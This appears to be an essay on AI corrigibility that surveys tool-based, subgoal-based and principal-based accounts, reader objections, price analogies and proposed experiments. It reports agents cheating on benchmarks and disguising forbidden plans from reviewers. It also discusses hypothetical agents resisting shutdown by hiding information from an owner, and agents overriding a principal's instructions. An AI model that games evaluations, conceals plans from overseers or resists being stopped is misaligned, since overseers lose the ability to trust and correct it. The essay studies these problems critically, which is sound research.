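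So people didn't need to choose the method, but they did choose the failures, build or select the benchmarks, and decide which losses of ability were unacceptable. As Chen and colleagues point out, the agents have nothing to work towards where no benchmark exists, and the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Even with the problem set up this carefully, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. Usually the agent re-ran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

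The second study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested how well models judge which research to do. Baig, Joren and Benton had a model write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time, plus or minus about ten points, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

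The corresponding figure for people is an estimated 77 per cent. Baig and colleagues got it by drawing a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair, so the two scores could come from different people. Agreement was 83 per cent for the 50 of the 92 proposal pairs in which another researcher had scored both. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the model had been able to form a considered opinion.

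The weakness seems to lie more in judging what is worth doing than in research generally. Sherburn (*TasteVal*, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and measured how well they chose experiments. Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with less than half the compute. frmsaul (*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, 2026) makes much the same distinction as Wentworth and Lorell, between tasks with a number to improve, which people can delegate, and choosing which numbers are worth improving.

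Neither Chen and colleagues nor Baig and colleagues tested whether a system accepts correction, so their results aren't evidence that tool-ness is the right account of corrigibility. Wentworth and Lorell's point doesn't depend on how good the models are. "Which of these two proposals would experts prefer?" is already a well-defined subproblem, and a tool could answer it. Even if a model predicted the experts' preference correctly for every pair, people would still have to decide whether to follow those preferences.

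### Readers' objections

One reader thought that neither corrigibility nor tool-ness implies the other. A corrigible AI might reason deeply about what people want and then do something sweeping and unique, with many side effects, such as reorganising a country's hospitals. That job isn't a gap that recurs in people's plans often enough to form a cluster, but we might still want the AI that does it to accept correction. Wentworth and Lorell would presumably advise the user to divide the job into smaller ones. That would be sensible, but it doesn't show that an AI that took on the whole job would be incorrigible.

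Conversely, a tool-like AI might be hard to correct. Wentworth and Lorell can call such an AI a bad tool for nearly every job. But because they leave correctability out of the definition, they can't rule out exceptions like the signal flare, a good tool that nobody can correct. Such exceptions are a serious problem because their claim uses the word "exactly".

Another reader instead defined a corrigible AI as one that obeys commands and affects the world only in ways its operators have approved. Before acting, it sets out its plan step by step, with all the effects it can predict, and the operators can veto any of them. If it later discovers an effect nobody has approved, it stops safely and asks. On this view, side effects are acceptable as long as the operators know about them and agree. The reader pointed out that people use industrial drills even though they vibrate and make a lot of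 noise.

This approach deals well with effects that some users want and others don't, because nobody has to decide in advance which ones count as interference. It also addresses manipulation directly, since the AI may influence its operators only by means they have approved, such as ordinary conversation. However, the operators have to understand what they are approving. The reader hopes that the effects even a very intelligent AI could predict would be few enough for a person to follow, but doesn't prove it. Asking for approval is also a way of influencing the operators, so each request would itself need approval. The reader's only solution was to build a few approved channels into the original design.

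A tool could combine the two ideas by keeping its side effects low by default and asking before causing any that the job needs. This would still protect plans nobody has mentioned, as Wentworth and Lorell's proposal does, and the operators would have far less to read.

A reply to the first objection suggested treating tool-ness as the *cause* of corrigibility in powerful systems. People know how to build tools and, according to this reply, know of no other feature they could build that leads to corrigibility. On this view, the danger is that safety advocates will suppress tool-like AI over speculative failures instead of fixing them, and will look for some other kind of corrigible system that can't exist. The claim that people know of no other feature is too strong, because researchers such as Nayebi and Christiano are pursuing different routes, though none has yet produced a powerful system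 that is reliably corrigible. The reply also abandons the original claim that corrigibility is just tool-ness. If tool-ness is only a route to corrigibility, some tools may not be corrigible, and designers would still have to find out what else those tools need.

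## Can subgoals explain corrigibility without the idea of a tool?

In January 2025 Wentworth and Lorell restated their account without the tool, but kept the subproblem and its limits on disrupting the rest of the plan. Wentworth presented this account as a claim about the world that could turn out to be false. He compared it to a farmer who wants his new hen to be third in the pecking order. That wish makes sense only because hens form a pecking order instead of pecking each other in circles. Likewise, this account of corrigibility makes sense only if the subproblems that come up in practice have such limits in common.

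The subgoal explanation is easier to test than Yudkowsky's hard problem because people solve subproblems all day, so researchers could look for the limits in ordinary plans. Wentworth suspects that the pattern Yudkowsky has in mind appears only in minds well beyond human ability, where testing it would be dangerous.

### A cake and a restaurant

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* starts with someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. They don't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But they have no cocoa powder and must go out to get some. If the oven melts or the eggs break while they are out, that matters, because they still need both for the cake. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits on damaging the other subgoals, much like the errand to buy yoghurt.

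Next, suppose a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. Making the cake is now a subgoal too. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to look after ingredients and equipment that any likely dish might need. Other chefs also work in the kitchen, so a chef who uses some eggs should put the rest back where the others expect to find them, or tell the others where they are.

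This gives Wentworth and Lorell a better argument for visibility than they had in 2024, because even a chef who never makes mistakes has to let the others know where the eggs are.

### Dropping the goal at the top

Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost any job in the restaurant. In the usual account of instrumental convergence, this gives a chef who cares only about this one cake a reason to grab them early. A chef who bakes the cake for the restaurant's sake would leave the plates for the others and might even clear a counter for them. Wentworth and Lorell stress that this behavior is part of having a subgoal and needs no special addition to the chef's reasoning.

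So far the chef is considerate only towards colleagues, and might not mind ruining a taxi driver in another city. But if nearly all plans depend on the same few resources, a chef who keeps those resources available will rarely obstruct anybody, whatever that person's final goal is. If the same policy works for so many final goals, perhaps an agent doesn't need one, and even its top-level goal could be the kind of subgoal that a general-purpose mind has to handle anyway.

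Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest building an AI that has no terminal goal and respects the subgoals that most plans in the world have in common. It would stay out of people's way. Unlike an AI that only tries to have little impact, it would also try to be predictable and to answer questions about what it is doing.

It isn't obvious what would make such an agent act. One commenter pictured goals as a diagram in which an arrow runs from each goal to the goal it serves. If no goal is terminal, the arrows must form a loop, as when a video-game player kills monsters to gain experience and gains experience to get better at killing monsters. Nobody has shown that an agent built around such a loop would be harmless. A more hopeful reading is that people give the agent its tasks, and the shared subgoals only limit how it does them.

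### What the chefs have in common

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accepted that an agent has good reason to want helpers it can stop or redirect, since a helper that makes money at the expense of the original goal has failed. But he objected that the chefs cooperate because they want the same thing. Two agents who know that they share a goal will naturally keep each other informed, whether or not that goal is instrumental. For Harms, the important question is whether people can build an AI that behaves like one of their own limbs and continues to do so when it is vastly more powerful than they are. He expected that an agent with no terminal goal would be fairly easy to make and would turn the universe into "batteries/black holes, computers, and robots".

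Harms also asked where the restaurant's owner was. If the owner wants to close a profitable restaurant and retire, a chef who cares only about its long-term success has a reason to hide letters from a buyer. This chef is considerate to every other chef, but the owner can't rely on the chef to accept being stopped. Sharing information with colleagues lets them see the work, but it doesn't give anyone the power to correct it.

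The reply to Harms was that he had been thinking about agents, while the idea was about goals. Each subgoal is a problem of finding the best solution within constraints that keep it from interfering with other subgoals. Wentworth and Lorell hope that roughly the same constraints apply to many different terminal goals. If so, designers could keep the constraints and discard the terminal goal. Turning the universe into batteries and robots would obstruct most other plans, so the constraints would rule it out. The agent might still build a lot of batteries, but it would leave room for other people's plans and make the batteries easy for them to use.

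Harms then described two ways to stop work on a subgoal from damaging the whole plan. One is to check every action against the final goal. This is impossible without a final goal, and even with one it soon takes a lot of computation. Ten robots with ten possible moves each have ten billion combinations to check. The other is to restrict each robot to local, reversible changes, which leaves only a hundred separate moves to check. According to the reply, this was the idea.

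Harms liked it better in this form, but expected the constraints to be either brittle or crippling. A rule against irreversible actions would forbid baking a cake, because breaking an egg is irreversible, and a rule that allowed small irreversible actions could allow a million of them. He would rather give the agent a rough sense of how reversible its actions should normally be, and have it stop and ask when something looks unusual. For that it needs a principal, meaning the person or group that it acts for and that may correct it. The agent that Wentworth and Lorell describe doesn't necessarily have one.

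### An agent that thinks it is flawed

Harms makes the principal central to his own account. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a corrigible agent as one that treats itself as "a flawed tool" and focuses on enabling its principal to fix its flaws and mistakes, the opposite of the genie in stories about being careful what you wish for. Potham and Harms want this to be the agent's only ultimate aim, so that it would keep itself running only for its principal's sake and would shut down when told to.

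In the 2024 proposal, people usefully think of the system as a tool, whereas Harms wants the system to think of itself as a faulty tool, something a screwdriver can't do.

Potham and Harms describe an agent whose principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry, but which gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. They count this as a failure of corrigibility because the agent produced a result its principal didn't expect. They say the same of an agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Corrigibility in this sense doesn't make an agent good, since much depends on the principal. They propose separate technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal wants.

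The subgoal account is less clear about the pantry example. Food is useful for many people's plans, so the agent has a reason to save the cans, but the principal's plans may depend on nobody eating them, which would be a reason to throw them away. Harms's agent can resolve this by asking, but an agent that only respects widely shared subgoals has to work out whose plans matter more.

### Prices instead of rules

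Another commenter suggested a way to avoid rigid constraints. A single AI in charge of a huge project couldn't plan every robot's movements together, so it might plan using an imaginary market with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and other resources. Corrigibility would then mean something like respecting the property rights in this market.

An invented example, not the commenter's, shows how this could work. Two jobs share 6 units of wood. The first is worth 12*x* − *x*² if it gets *x* units, and the second is worth 8*y* − *y*² if it gets *y*. If the first job gets wood as long as each unit adds value, it gets all 6 units, because even the sixth adds 1. The total value is then 36, but the second job gets nothing, although a single unit would have been worth 7 there.

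Now the AI charges each job for the wood it uses. At a price of 2 per unit, the jobs would use 5 and 3 units, which is more than the AI has. At a price of 6 they would use 3 and 1, which leaves some over. At a price of 4 they would use 4 and 2, which is exactly the amount available. The first job is then worth 32 and the second 12, for a total of 44. As with the price on an hour of the road trip, the amount for each job can be chosen without any information about the other job.

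A reply sketched a proof that, under general assumptions, every efficient way of sharing scarce resources corresponds to a set of prices. The proof assumes that people never prefer less of a good and that their demand for it doesn't depend on who else has it. The second assumption fails for social media, where people want to be on whichever site others use.

The wood example also depends on each extra unit being worth less than the last. Suppose instead that each of the two jobs is to build a table that needs 4 units of wood and is worth 20. At a price below 5 per unit, both tables are worth building but there isn't enough wood, and above 5 neither is worth building. At exactly 5, building either table just breaks even, so the price can't determine which one to build.

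The commenter expected an AI to notice any effect that had no price and give it one. Harms thought this might sometimes be harder than being cautious. For instance, it could be impractical to price damage to the AI's reputation when people react to its behaviour in complicated ways. The reply was that the constraints were never meant to be rigid. In terms of prices, the conjecture is that very different top-level goals lead to roughly the same division of property rights.

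Prices have two further weaknesses as an account of corrigibility. First, they protect only the plans included in the calculation. If the second job belongs to a person whose plans the AI ignores, the price of wood falls to zero and the first job takes all 6 units. Second, prices permit any action that is valuable enough. If the AI weighs its owner's wish to switch it off against the value of finishing a job, a valuable enough job will outweigh that wish. The owner's right to stop the AI would have to be exempt from such trade-offs.

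### Whose plans count?

One commenter argued that an agent probably has to care about others for some reason before it will respect their subgoals. On a camping trip, the commenter's friend had played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The others saw no harm in it because there were no other people for hundreds of metres, but the commenter was thinking of the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. Someone replied that chefs' consideration for each other similarly does little to keep a restaurant kitchen liveable for cockroaches, but still saw some promise in the proposal, since designers might only need to aim at a broad range of acceptable goals rather than one exact goal.

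The most serious objection to dropping the terminal goal is that which subgoals are widely shared depends on whose goals we count. Nearly all human plans require breathable air, but a robot's plans may not, and air makes metal rust. An AI that counted every *possible* goal equally might not protect air. To make it prioritize human goals, designers would have to specify whose plans matter, which is part of what they hoped to avoid by leaving out the terminal goal.

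People who share a goal sometimes have good reason to obstruct each other. A commenter pointed out that a restaurant may have to close for renovation. The closure stops the other chefs from cooking or earning money there, though the renovation may be best for the restaurant in the long run. Prices could help the planner compare the lost weeks with the value of the extra seats, but only if the planner knew what the restaurant was for. Another commenter replied that a well-made helper should still accept being shut down and not subvert the goal it serves, though it might lack other parts of corrigibility, such as short-sightedness.

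Another problem is conflict. One commenter says the argument "completely breaks down" in law enforcement and warfare. Bombs destroy whatever is near the target as well as the target itself. Someone facing an enemy also has reason to be unpredictable, distrust what others say and seize resources before the enemy does, which is nearly the opposite of how the chefs behave. Another reader replied that the idea could still be useful for automating alignment research, where there is much less opposition. That is a sensible use, but someone may still try to steal or sabotage the system that does the research.

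Another comment claimed that the reasoning fails as soon as one agent has a decisive advantage, because nobody else's goals can then constrain it. This is too quick, because in Wentworth and Lorell's account the limits come from the agent's own goals, not from what others could do to it. Still, power could remove some of the chef's reasons for being considerate. For example, a chef who can cook every dish alone doesn't need to tell anyone where the eggs are.

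### How could anyone test it?

Wentworth and Lorell propose that theorists choose a class of optimisation problems and a way to divide them into subproblems, then work out the implied constraints in examples. The theorists would repeat this for other classes, look for what the constraints have in common, and try to show that there is one right way to state it. One reader thought some of the mathematics might already exist in attainable utility preservation, an older proposal by Alex Turner that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

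Wentworth and Lorell suggest experiments that train a system to work with many copies of itself, or with other systems, towards shared goals in a varied environment. Harms's first objection applies here too, because systems that share a goal may cooperate for that reason alone. A better test would put someone with an unrelated project in the same environment and check whether the system leaves them any room to work.

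One commenter had already tried a much more informal test, repeatedly splitting personal goals into smaller ones to see whether the pieces looked like natural units. They didn't, and the commenter became more pessimistic but later decided the examples were weak evidence.

Potham and Harms plan a larger programme for Harms's version. They would train language models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to be corrigible and nothing else. The principal would tell a model how to treat other users and later give it a conflicting instruction, to see whether it follows the new one. They report no results yet.

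*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) takes a different approach. It gives a formal method for turning nearly any goal into a version that allows changes requested through designated channels, without making the agent worse at its work. When the agent accepts a change, it receives the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent the change at no cost, so it gains nothing by resisting. This suggests that an agent can keep a terminal goal and still let people change it, though it doesn't show whether subgoals have natural limits.

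### Does corrigibility depend on the mind that thinks about it?

In 2024 Yudkowsky raised the possibility that an AI would not share our concept of corrigibility even if we had a good one. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well when it is predicting the natural world, so it may well think about electrons. He expects much larger differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. One of his examples is "easy to understand". What people find easy depends on how human brains work, and an AI that never experiences effort may have no similar idea. He considers corrigibility and human values "heavily reflective" too.

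Wentworth answered about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in the way people do, although it might need the concept to predict them. But he had come to think that corrigibility may not be reflective. Yudkowsky describes it reflectively, as how an error-prone AI would want an AI of its own to behave, but the behaviour itself may be much simpler. Similarly, we can describe a book as the one somebody's sister would choose, but someone could find that book without knowing anything about her. Wentworth thinks the account of subgoals may describe the behaviour directly, and that it may be what corrigibility is, if corrigibility has a simple core at all.

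Yudkowsky also doubts that current training methods can reliably point an AI at any chosen concept, even one the AI already has. Wentworth shares this doubt, so a good account of subgoals would still leave the problem of getting an AI to follow it.

The restaurant example gives Wentworth's view some support, because an AI can learn both where the eggs belong in the kitchen and what the other chefs would need in order to find a note about them clear. Harms's definition is more vulnerable to Yudkowsky's worry, because an agent can't treat itself as flawed without some idea of its own flaws. If shared constraints turn out to be too brittle and an AI also needs that kind of self-doubt, it will need a reflective concept.
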